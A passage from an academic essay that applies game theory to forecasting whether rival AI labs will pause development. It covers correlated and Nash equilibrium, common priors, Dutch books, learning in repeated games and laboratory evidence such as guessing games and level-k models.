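Aumann's prior covers the players' own actions, so A starts with a probability that it will pause. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that someone who is still deliberating can coherently have such probabilities. The difficulty is that if A thinks it is 40% likely to pause, it should be willing to bet on its own pause at those odds, but it can win the bet by pausing.

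Aumann replies that the model represents the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what either lab will do. A's action has to be in the model because B is uncertain about it, and A has to think about B's uncertainty. When A decides, it relies on the information that led to its choice, such as its impression of the meeting, and learns nothing about B from the choice itself.

This is a good answer for a forecaster, who is outside both labs, but it leaves open whether the prior describes anything A itself believes. Guilhem Lecouteux argues in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players* that it doesn't, and calls the players' priors a "mere mathematical artefact". He also argues that assuming common belief in rationality within this framework amounts to assuming that players play an equilibrium. In his view, the theory gives a Bayesian description of people already committed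 to equilibrium play, so it can't explain why they play it.

The 40 meetings illustrate his point. A modeller could have started with 90% and 30% and looked for frequencies to match, which is how one finds such an example. So A's 90% need not have come from the frequencies, though it is natural to say it did. Unless there is a record of similar meetings, the frequencies add nothing to what we know about A.

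Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, raises a different objection. As he reads Aumann's model, each player knows how the others will respond, and the others keep to their strategies even if that player does something else. Frahm argues that both can't be true. Suppose lab A pauses and lab B knows it. If A switched to Continue and B carried on as before, B would be wrong about A. So if both labs are always right about each other, neither can change its action alone, and it makes no sense to ask whether A would gain by doing so. In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) concludes that correlated equilibrium doesn't necessarily follow from Bayesian rationality.

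This seems too strong as an objection to using the concept for two secretive labs. It assumes that B would still be right about A if A acted differently. But if B can't see what A does, B can't adjust, and A can reasonably take B's action as fixed.

Frahm's distinction matters more when the labs' choices are linked. The game with the payoff of 5 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which continuing is each lab's dominant action but both labs would do better if both paused. Suppose A is convinced that B will do whatever A does, perhaps because the two have similar leaders and evidence. Then A compares 4 from pausing with 2 from continuing, and may pause. Frahm thinks this kind of interdependence can explain why players sometimes cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Most game theorists would answer that being similar to B doesn't give A any influence over B's choice, so A would still gain by continuing.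 But a forecaster who puts B's probability of pausing at 0 is assuming that B agrees with those game theorists.

### Should rational people share a prior?

Aumann admits that the common prior is the only part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People ask experts how likely something is and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but they can't sensibly ask an expert what they ought to like. This suggests to him that probabilities should depend on information. He sees no rational basis for two people to disagree if they have always had exactly the same information.

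He also argues that theorists can't conclude much without the assumption. He describes a zero-sum game with a single obvious solution, in which the row player wins 1 from the column player. If the players may have different priors, there is also a "subjective" correlated equilibrium in which each expects to win 3, though they can't both be right because the game is zero-sum.

On the other side, Frahm quotes Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability Aumann builds on. Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might be more or less confident in the same claim. According to Frahm, the economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that it makes little sense to let people have personal beliefs and then require them to be equal. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, also calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's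 claim about Bayesian rationality depends on it.

Aumann's practical argument is a weak guide to what labs believe, because people may disagree in ways their information can't explain, even if that is inconvenient for theorists. His comparison with expert advice is better, because it shows that we treat some probabilities as more reasonable than others. But to get a common prior, he needs the same evidence to support only one probability, which is much harder to believe about an event like an unprecedented pause. Two boards could read the same safety report and disagree about how a rival will react to it without either having made a mistake.

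### Betting against both labs at once

Nau tries to derive an equilibrium without assuming that the players started with the same beliefs. He builds on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea that if someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, a bettor can offer them a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose them money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and beliefs are coherent if they don't allow one. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* applies this test to all the players together. They reveal their probabilities and payoffs by accepting bets, and they pass if no outsider can combine those bets into a certain profit.

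The mismatched labs can fail this test. A thinks B is 90% likely to pause, so it would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if B pauses. B has already decided to continue, so it would sell one for 5 cents. An outsider who buys from B and sells to A makes 85 cents from the two labs whatever B does, even though neither lab has broken the rules of probability on its own.

B's price also reveals its decision, and a sensible A would then withdraw its offer. A fairer test uses only bets that follow from the payoffs. If A pauses, it shows that it prefers the payoffs from Pause to those from Continue, so it should accept a small bet on the difference that takes effect only if it pauses. In the original game, that bet wins 1 if B pauses and loses 2 if B continues. In the game with the payoff of 5, the bet loses 1 or 2, depending on B's choice, so a lab that paused would give the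 outsider a certain profit.

An outsider can't construct a Dutch book from a set of bets if some probability distribution gives every bet an expected value of at least 0. For the bets on payoff differences, this requirement is Aumann's inequality. The same distribution then applies to both labs, as if they had a common prior. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, their choices don't have to be statistically independent. The pattern from the 40 meetings meets this requirement, including the 3 cases in which A pauses alone.

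It isn't clear why a lab should care whether it passes this test. A middleman can profit from any two people who disagree, say about whether it will rain, and each will still think their own bet was a good one. Neither has reason to mind their combined loss unless they share their finances. Nau's argument makes a common prior more plausible where people bet against one another in public and adjust their prices, but two labs that keep their plans secret are in a very different position.

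### Knowing what the other side believes

The mismatch can't occur if A also knows what B believes. If A knows B's payoffs, that B is rational, and that B thinks A is only 30% likely to pause, then A knows that B will continue, so it can't still think B is 90% likely to pause.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, prove the general result for two players. If each player knows (assigns probability 1 to) both players' payoffs, that both are rational, and what each believes about the other's choice, then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a common prior or common knowledge of any of these facts, so neither has to know that the other knows them.

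In the original game, this leaves only the three equilibria's beliefs, with both labs at 0, both at 2/3 or both at 1. The assumption that B knows A's belief excluded the market's 40% as a belief for A.

In 1987 Aumann called mixed equilibria rather unnatural because they require players to act as if each always knew what the others believed about him. The 1995 theorem shows that without this knowledge, the mismatch remains possible even when players have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality.

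Pacuit and Roy stress that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium, although game theorists had often written as if it were necessary. It isn't sufficient because rational players can misjudge each other, as the hopeful and gloomy labs show. Players can also end up in equilibrium without it, as in one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, where two players play an equilibrium although one of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is choosing irrationally.

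With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. The players must still know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but they must also have a common prior, and their beliefs about one another's choices must be common knowledge. One reason is that A and B may disagree about what C will do, which leaves no single belief about C to use in the equilibrium. Agreement isn't enough, because C may think that A's and B's choices are correlated.

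Aumann and Brandenburger show this with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, one trying to match and the other trying not to. A third player can take a safe payoff of 2, or a gamble that pays 3 if the first two match and 0 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first two choose at random and match half the time, so the gamble is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the safe 2. But if everyone agrees that each of the first two is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and the third player also thinks they are 75% likely to match, the gamble is worth 2.25 to the third player, who takes it. These beliefs don't form a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone is rational and agrees about each individual player.

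A player can expect two others' choices to be correlated without suspecting a conspiracy. In Aumann's 1987 example, someone knows that two other people went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches, and so expects them to act alike without knowing how. An AI lab might think the same about two rivals with similar backgrounds. Aumann and Brandenburger's stronger conditions rule out such correlations in the players' beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger also show that neither the common prior nor the common knowledge of beliefs can be dropped, even when everyone agrees about each individual player.

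### What an outsider could claim to know

A forecaster watching two labs can't be sure of even the first assumption. If a lab that continues alone gets 5 and B treats A's choice as fixed, B's rationality would be enough to predict its choice, but the forecaster doesn't know that payoff. If it is 3, establishing that the labs are certain of each other's rationality wouldn't improve her forecast.

The further assumptions are harder to support. A common prior allows each lab to have private information, such as tests of its unreleased models, but it doesn't allow two boards to read the same evidence differently. Applying the result for two players also requires showing that each lab knows what the other believes about it. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that this may seem unlikely, and give the example of a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain,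 and so knows what he expects of her. There are no such statistics for a handful of AI labs, or for the governments of the US and China.

A prediction market might partly fill the gap, because both labs can see the price. If A took the market's 40% as B's belief about A, it would conclude that B will continue in the original game, and would continue too. But B may know things that the traders don't, and A can't check how B interpreted the price. Governments often have reasons to hide what they think of a rival, so it would be even harder for a forecaster to claim that one state knows another's beliefs.

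Choices can be easier to observe than beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know anything about each other's beliefs. If labs or states could monitor each other's training runs and still change course, a forecaster would have good reason to doubt that a pause by only one of them would last, but she might not be able to predict how it would end. In the original game, if A has paused and B is continuing, A would do better to resume and B would do better to pause. If B changes course first, both pause, and if A does, both continue.

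## Whether beliefs about a rival can be measured and learned

The arguments so far assume that lab A assigns a probability to lab B pausing. Decision theorists have a standard definition of such a probability, but it has problems when the uncertain event is a rival's choice. Even if A has a probability, the labs' beliefs are guaranteed to form an equilibrium only if each lab knows what the other believes. Labs that don't know this might still reach an equilibrium by watching each other for long enough, so it matters how much they can learn from experience.

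### A bet that changes the game

Decision theorists usually define a person's subjective probability by her preferences between bets. If she is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and one that pays a dollar with a known chance of 40%, her probability of rain is 40%. The weather doesn't depend on which ticket she holds.

A rival's choice might. As Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, point out, a bet on a rival's move gives the player an option that she didn't have before, and a rival who knows this may act differently. They start from an easy coordination game, with the row player's payoff first:

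| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players would presumably choose the outcome that gives them 7. To measure what the row player thinks of Left, we could offer her a side bet that pays 8 if the column player chooses it. If we also offer the column player 8 if the row player chooses Top, the game becomes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
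| Bottom | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which the best outcome for both players requires each to take a risk. Top and Left together now give each player 9, but Top may yield 0, while Bottom yields at least 7. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how to choose among equilibria selects Bottom and Right in the first game and Top and Left in the second. If players follow that theory, the bets change the choices whose probabilities they were supposed to measure.

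Yet the bets don't change any best response. In both games, the row player should choose Top only if she is more than 7/8 sure that the column player will choose Left, because she gains 1 from Top if she is right and loses 7 if she is wrong. The bets change only the players' reasons for expecting one equilibrium rather than another. Aumann and Dreze accept that side bets would work if it were common knowledge among the players that the two games are essentially the same.

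The original two-lab game can be built in the same way. Suppose both labs get 1 if both pause, 2 if both continue and 0 if they choose differently. Both labs then prefer the outcome where both continue. Giving each lab a bet that pays 3 when its rival pauses produces the original payoffs, and both labs now prefer the outcome where both pause. But A should still pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

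Small bets should avoid this problem in practice. In the first example, the bets have to be worth more than 6 to make Top and Left the better outcome, and a dollar is far too little to change what an AI company wants. A forecaster who isn't part of the game can bet on it much as she would on the weather, as long as the labs don't care about her bet. The objection is therefore mainly about how to define a player's own belief, and it doesn't rule out using prediction-market prices.

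Aumann and Dreze argue that keeping the bet secret does not avoid the problem. If the rival thinks a bet is possible, they are already playing a different game, and if they "know" there is no bet, they know something false. This objection is serious within a theory whose players know the rules, but it has less force for real people, who are often certain of things that aren't true.

### Lotteries over strategies and outcomes

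Aumann and Dreze's own solution uses only strategies and outcomes already in the game. The player compares lotteries with known odds, where a prize is either an outcome of the game or playing the game with a particular strategy. They assume that her preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and that she prefers one lottery to another if it gives a better result whatever the rival does. They prove that she then ranks the lotteries by expected utility, as if she had assigned a probability to each of the rival's strategies.

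We can measure A's belief about what B will do without giving either lab a bet on the other. Suppose A is indifferent between playing Pause and a lottery with a 40% chance of both labs pausing and a 60% chance of A pausing alone. The lottery is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and Pause is worth 4*p*, where *p* is A's probability that B will pause, so *p* is 0.4. A should then also be indifferent between playing Continue and a lottery with a 40% chance of A continuing alone and a 60% chance of both labs continuing, since each is worth 2.4.

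The probabilities aren't always unique. If B could pause either out of caution or for lack of chips, and A's payoff were the same in both cases, the lotteries would reveal only the total probability of a pause. That total is enough for A's decision, though a forecaster might also want to know how likely each reason is.

Observing the preferences is a harder problem. We normally find out which of two options someone prefers by making her choose between them, but in a game, forcing that choice changes the situation. For example, if a regulator took away A's option to continue, B would expect A to pause and would pause too. Pausing would then be worth 4 to A, even if A's earlier doubts about B had made it worth only 1.6.

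Aumann and Dreze admit that they have no fully satisfactory answer. They compare preferences to mass and energy, which physicists can't observe directly but can infer from a theory with observable consequences. The comparison seems generous, because physicists can measure a mass in many independent ways, whereas an analyst may have only an executive's answers to hypothetical questions. Kadane, Levi and colleagues claim that an analyst can elicit beliefs about opponents in the same way as any other beliefs. This claim is therefore too strong if it means offering the players real bets, but more plausible if it means asking them.

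The theorem fits Kadane and Larkey's position well, because it doesn't limit which probabilities A may hold or assume that B's choice is optimal. It is also compatible with Aumann's earlier demand that beliefs take account of rationality, but that demand needs a separate argument.

Ten years earlier, Mariotti (1995) had argued in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality* that the conflict goes deeper, because two of the less controversial axioms of Savage's decision theory, ordering and dominance, are incompatible with some elementary principles of game theory. Ordering means that a person can rank her options consistently, and dominance means that she prefers an option that does better whatever happens. Mariotti blamed the conflict on the framework in which people choose acts and nature determines the state of the world. He concluded, in a passage that Aumann and Dreze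 quote, that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory".

The regulator's ban shows why someone might want to divorce game theory from decision theory. Taking away A's option to continue changes what B will do, and so how good it is for A to pause, whereas taking away a person's umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain. Aumann and Dreze credit Mariotti with the idea that players should rank only the strategies available in the game at hand. They think decision theory still works with this restriction, and for a fixed game they seem to be right. But A's probability then applies only to that game, so a forecaster can't assume that the market's 40% would still apply after a new fine or treaty had changed the labs' options or payoffs.

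### Two starting points, two endings

A well-defined belief may still be badly wrong. If the labs face the same choice many times, each can correct its belief by watching the other.

In a simple version, each lab keeps one weight for Pause and one for Continue. After every round it adds 1 to the weight for whatever its rival did, and its probability of a pause is Pause's share of the total. Game theorists call this fictitious play. As Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes, it is equivalent to Bayesian updating by players who care only about the current round and think that the rival has a fixed but unknown chance of choosing each action. (Their prior over that chance is a beta distribution.)

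Suppose the labs play the original game and choose Continue when indifferent. B starts with weights of 1 for Pause and 1 for Continue, while A starts with 9 and 1.

| Round | A's weights | A's probability that B pauses | A's choice | B's weights | B's probability that A pauses | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 1 | 0.90 | Pause | 1, 1 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 2 | 9, 2 | 0.82 | Pause | 2, 1 | 2/3 | Continue |
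| 3 | 9, 3 | 0.75 | Pause | 3, 1 | 0.75 | Pause |
| 4 | 10, 3 | 0.77 | Pause | 4, 1 | 0.80 | Pause |

A's confidence falls for two rounds but stays above 2/3 just long enough to persuade B. After that, each pause makes both labs more confident, and they pause in every later round.

Now suppose A starts with 4 and 1 instead.

| Round | A's weights | A's probability that B pauses | A's choice | B's weights | B's probability that A pauses | B's choice |
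|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 | 0.80 | Pause | 1, 1 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | Continue | 2, 1 | 2/3 | Continue |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 0.57 | Continue | 2, 2 | 0.50 | Continue |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 0.50 | Continue | 2, 3 | 0.40 | Continue |

Here A stops pausing one round too early. If it had paused once more, B would have put the probability that A would pause again at 3/4 and paused too. Instead, both labs continue from round 2 on, and each round confirms their pessimistic beliefs about each other.

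Learning leads to an equilibrium in both cases, but the starting beliefs determine which one. With weights of 16 and 4, A would also begin at 80%, but it would change its mind more slowly, and both labs would pause from round 3. A forecaster therefore needs to know how firmly A holds its belief as well as the starting probability. The outcome in the second case also depends on how ties are broken, since both labs would have ended up pausing if they had broken ties in favour of Pause.

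### When learning leads to equilibrium

In fictitious play, each lab wrongly assumes that its rival has a fixed chance of pausing, when the rival is in fact reacting to what it sees. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, allow for beliefs that take such reactions into account. Their players have beliefs about one another's strategies for an infinitely repeated game, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history. The players know their own payoffs, choose best responses and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

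If players' beliefs about their rivals are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives some probability, however small, to the rival's actual strategy. The players don't need a common prior.

This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can differ from an equilibrium of a single round. For example, if a lab that continues alone gets 5, both labs can pause in every round because each threatens to continue in all later rounds if the other continues once. A lab that breaks the pattern gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 every time. It gains nothing by breaking the pattern if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. So if the labs expect to meet again, a forecaster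 can't put the probability of a pause at 0, even when Continue is dominant in a single round.

Nachbar notes that players can correctly predict how a game will go and still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. This matters for policy because two labs that have always paused together may not know whether a single breach would end the arrangement.

The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because no belief can prepare a player for every possible rival. Whatever method A uses to forecast B, B could have a strategy of pausing whenever A thinks a pause is at most 50% likely and continuing otherwise. A's probability of a pause would then be wrong by at least a half in every round. A therefore has to leave some strategies out, and the problem is choosing which ones without already assuming an equilibrium.

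Nachbar considers sets of strategies that players might find natural, such as all those simple enough for a short computer program. He requires a set to be neutral, meaning, among other things, that it treats both players alike and includes trivial variants of its strategies. He proves that if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any other), sufficiently impatient players can't have beliefs that both let them learn to predict every strategy in the set and leave them with a best response inside it. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy "that his opponent was certain would not be played".

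His example is the heads-or-tails game in which one player tries to match the other. Suppose each player thinks the other will always choose heads, always choose tails, or toss a fair coin every time. The matcher's best plan is then to copy the opponent's first move in every later round, and the opponent's is to play the opposite of the matcher's first move. Neither expected the other to use such a plan. If both start with heads, the matcher stays with heads and the opponent switches to tails for good. Having seen both heads and tails, the matcher concludes that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, and she may go on losing every round, convinced that she is just unlucky.

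Nachbar claims only that caution isn't enough to prevent learning from failing, not that failure is certain or even likely. He extends the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that the result demands too much, because players need to learn only the courses of play that result when both choose well, not every possible course. Some of the rivals that cause trouble in Nachbar's proof are also acting against their own interests.

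With this weaker requirement, Norman shows that Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many coordination games. In one of his examples, the players know that their rival's strategy depends on memory of only a limited number of rounds, and they start with a uniform prior over all such strategies. The original two-lab game has the structure he needs, since its pure equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the labs make the same choice. So Nachbar's result isn't a strong reason to doubt that two labs could learn to coordinate, though this doesn't determine which outcome they would coordinate on.

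### When someone must always be wrong

Norman's reply doesn't help in games whose only equilibria are mixed. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young prove a stronger negative result for such games without assuming anything about the players' priors or how they learn from each other's actions.

They again use the heads-or-tails game, but now the prizes are treats such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Suppose A predicts that B will probably choose tails, and so A chooses tails for certain. If B is good at predicting A, B predicts this and chooses heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If tastes are drawn at random from a continuous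 range, the probability of such a tie is 0.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of patience. Their main theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which players mix all their actions in every equilibrium and the payoffs include small, private random differences. In these games, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

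The original two-lab game isn't of this kind, because the labs can settle on a pure equilibrium. A closer match would be a game in which an inspector chooses which of two data centres to visit and a lab tries to hide a forbidden training run in the other. Each would keep trying to outguess the other, and a good prediction of either player's choice would give that player a reason to change it.

An outside forecaster may be better off than either player. Foster and Young stress that the players' average behaviour can still be regular, and in fictitious play of the heads-or-tails game the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. The forecaster might therefore estimate fairly well how often inspectors will catch a cheat, even if nobody can predict where they will go next.

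### A choice made once

All these results concern games with infinitely many rounds, but a government may decide only once whether to ratify a treaty, and a lab may face only a few decisions about halting its training. In both tables above, A pauses alone in the first round. If the game ended there, the labs would have reached neither pure equilibrium and would have had no time to learn and correct their choices.

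In a one-off case, a defender of the equilibrium view therefore can't appeal to learning between these two actors. She has to argue that they already know enough about each other's beliefs, or that they have learned what to expect from similar decisions elsewhere. A defender of the decision-analytic view has to justify the starting beliefs, because the forecast depends almost entirely on them. One round of evidence only lowers A's probability from 90% to 82%.

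A few rounds may not be enough either. In the first table, A gets nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and then 4 in each later round, while each lab would get 2 per round if both always continued. A's total catches up only in round 4 and is ahead from round 5. If A expected fewer than five rounds, it would have no reason to accept the early losses to win B's trust.

A treaty could create more rounds by dividing a long halt into short stages, with a report or an inspection after each. Each side would then have less to lose from pausing alone at any stage, and could respond to what the other had done. But the labs could use behavior in the earlier stages to predict behavior in the later ones only if the payoffs were similar. A rival that keeps to a six-week pause might still break a longer one if it thought it would lose the lead by pausing.

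## Laboratory experiments on how people choose and what they expect

When an AI company or a government decides only once, a forecast of its choice depends heavily on what it believes at the start and whether it acts on that belief. In a laboratory, economists can fix the payoffs, watch people's first choices and ask what they expect others to do. These experiments test equilibrium reasoning more fairly than predictions about AI companies do, because a failed prediction about a company may only mean that the forecaster got its payoffs wrong.

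### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100. The person whose number was closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. The fraction was one-half in three groups and two-thirds in four, and the players knew which fraction applied.

Suppose the fraction is two-thirds. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67, and nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If everyone sees this, the average can't be above 67, so the target can't be above 44. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 30, then 20, and eventually 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Eliminating inferior choices therefore leads to a single answer in this game, although it doesn't help a forecaster in the original two-lab game.

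In the first round, nobody in these seven groups chose 0. The average was about 37 when the fraction was two-thirds and 27 when it was one-half. The best choices would have been about 25 and 13.5, so a player who chose the equilibrium number, 0, would almost certainly have lost.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. The middle choice (the median) fell quickly in every group:

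| Round | Group medians, fraction one-half | Group medians, fraction two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 to 30 | 28 to 35 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 | 17 to 29 |
| 3 | 2.1 to 3.3 | 9 to 14 |
| 4 | 0.33 to 2 | 3 to 10 |

The players' numbers fell mainly because each round started from a lower average. If a player expects the others to repeat the last average, she should choose two-thirds of it. If she expects them all to reason that way, she should choose two-thirds of that number. This second step was the most common in each of the later rounds, and Nagel found no general move to deeper reasoning.

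Three more groups aimed for four-thirds of the average. Here, everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 100 are both equilibria, so the theory doesn't predict which one players will choose. Choices averaged 60 in the first round and then rose, and 68% of players chose 100 in the fourth. As in fictitious play, equilibrium predicted people's final choices fairly well but their first choices poorly.

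### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning models those first choices. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, so her average guess is 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0, so she picks two-thirds of 50, which is 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1, so she picks 22. In Nagel's first round, nearly half the choices were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most 10% were at level 3 or beyond.

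It seems odd for a level-2 player to think that everyone else is at exactly level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player expects a mixture of people who think fewer steps than she does. The share of players who think *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *τ* is the average number of steps. A player who thinks *k* steps believes that the share of others thinking *h* steps is

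*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], for *h* below *k*.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player is right about the relative numbers of people who reason fewer steps than she does, but wrongly thinks that nobody reasons as far as she does. The median estimate of *τ*, the average number of reasoning steps, was 1.61 across 24 sets of guessing-game data, and they suggest 1.5 for other games.

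With *τ* at 1.5, the model makes a definite prediction for the original two-lab game, in which a lab should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause:

- Step 0 (22% of players) chooses at random, so half of them pause.
- Step 1 (33%) thinks the rival is 50% likely to pause, and continues.
- Step 2 (25%) thinks that 40% of rivals are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. That makes a pause only 20% likely, so step 2 continues.
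- Higher steps (19%) think a pause is even less likely, and continue.

So about 11% of players pause. This gives the forecaster one number instead of the three equilibrium probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1. But she gets the same 11% if the payoff to a lab that continues alone is changed to 5, even though that change removes two of the three equilibria.

The prediction also depends heavily on how step-0 players are assumed to choose. Camerer and colleagues call their assumption of random choice a placeholder. Suppose instead that step-0 players pause 80% of the time, perhaps because pausing sounds responsible. Step-1 players then expect a pause and pause too, as do players at every higher step, and the prediction rises from 11% to 96%. If step-0 players simply carry on as before, it falls to 0. As in Myerson's regress, further reasoning only amplifies the starting guess. A forecaster studying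 an AI company would have to decide what an unstrategic choice looks like there, without help from the guessing game.

Equilibrium predicts choices more accurately in some games. In one that Camerer and colleagues describe, players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The first time they play, the number who enter is very close to the equilibrium number. A likely reason is that mistakes correct themselves in this game, whereas they reinforce each other in the two-lab game. A player who expects too few others to enter the market has a reason to enter herself.

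The cognitive hierarchy model also predicts some games badly. In the two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. The model predicts that everyone who thinks at least one step will choose 0, which is about 78% of people if *τ* is 1.5, but far fewer do. A forecaster should therefore be wary of assuming that people will spot the best action just because it is best whatever the other player does.

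### Costly mistakes are rarer

People also make mistakes, and they make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. Rosenthal's formula for doubtful moves had this property. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built a whole solution concept on it in 1995, quantal response equilibrium. In the usual version, a player chooses action *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = exp[*λu*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*λu*(*b*)]

where *u* is an action's expected payoff, the sum covers all her actions, and *λ* is her sensitivity to payoffs. If *λ* is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses a best response.

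In the original two-lab game, pausing is worth 3*p* − 2 more than continuing, where *p* is the probability that the rival pauses. If both labs behave alike, *p* must satisfy

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*λ*(3*p* − 2)])

The solution is 50% when *λ* is 0, about 20% when *λ* is 1, and 2% when *λ* is 2. At much higher values of *λ* there are several solutions, and the one that theorists usually follow leads to both labs continuing.

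Equilibrium requires players to choose best responses and to hold correct beliefs about each other, and each of the two models drops one of these requirements. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but are right about how often others make them, which keeps the consistency that Harsanyi wanted. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who think at all choose best responses to their beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, as Kadane and Larkey allowed.

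A practical drawback of using quantal response to forecast AI labs is that its predictions depend on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the Nash equilibria, but it changes the quantal response prediction just as multiplying *λ* by ten would. The payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 have no natural unit, so a forecaster can't take a *λ* estimated from people who played for dollars and apply it to two companies.

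### Predicting choices the models haven't seen

A flexible model can fit existing data well and still predict new choices badly. To guard against this, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted each model to part of the data from ten published data sets of two-player games and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices in the rest. They repeated this with different splits to compare the models.

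The Nash equilibrium model predicted worse than the behavioural models. Wright and Leyton-Brown also cite earlier evidence that even professional game theorists often don't choose as equilibrium predicts. Of the established models, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's predicted best. It assumes that people reason through a limited number of steps and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. With a *λ* of 1 in the original two-lab game, for example, level 0 pauses half the time, level 1 pauses 38% of the time, and level 2, if it judges level 1 correctly, pauses 30% of the time. The comparison gave much the same results whether or not the games had dominated actions or several equilibria.

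This is good evidence for the predictions but weaker evidence that people think in levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the best-fitting parameters of the Stahl–Wilson model didn't make sense as descriptions of how players reason, and that a simpler variant predicted better.

They also put *τ* between 0.51 and 0.59, far below Camerer and colleagues' estimate. With those values, 28% to 30% of players would pause in the two-lab game, not 11%. Part of the gap may arise because the cognitive hierarchy allows only step-0 players to make mistakes, so any careless choice raises the estimated share of people who don't think. The forecaster would be unwise to treat 11% as a precise estimate, even if she accepted the assumption about step 0.

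In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on people's first choices in a very large collection of two-player games, and it predicted those choices better than the leading theories did. Their analysis suggests that people's ability to choose a best response and to reason about the other player depends on the game's complexity. If so, no single value of *τ* or *λ* will suit every game, and a forecaster needs to consider how hard the labs' problem seems to the people who must solve it.

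### What players say they expect

All these models infer beliefs from choices. A player who picks 33 in the guessing game acts as if she expects the others to average 50, when they in fact averaged 37. But she may not have had that belief, or any definite belief. Other experimenters have therefore asked players how likely they think each of the opponent's actions is. They pay players for accuracy, using a rule like the Brier score, so a player who wants the highest average winnings should report what she really thinks.

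In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002), Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had people play the same game repeatedly and state what they expected their opponent to do. The stated beliefs were very different from those of fictitious play, a learning rule that simply counts the opponent's past choices, and they predicted players' choices better. This supports the view that people hold beliefs about opponents and act on them, but it counts against fictitious play, which theorists often use.

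Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker got a less encouraging result in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their players faced a series of different games with no chance to learn, which is closer to a lab's first decision about a pause. The players' choices were often inconsistent with what they said they expected their opponents to do. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing.

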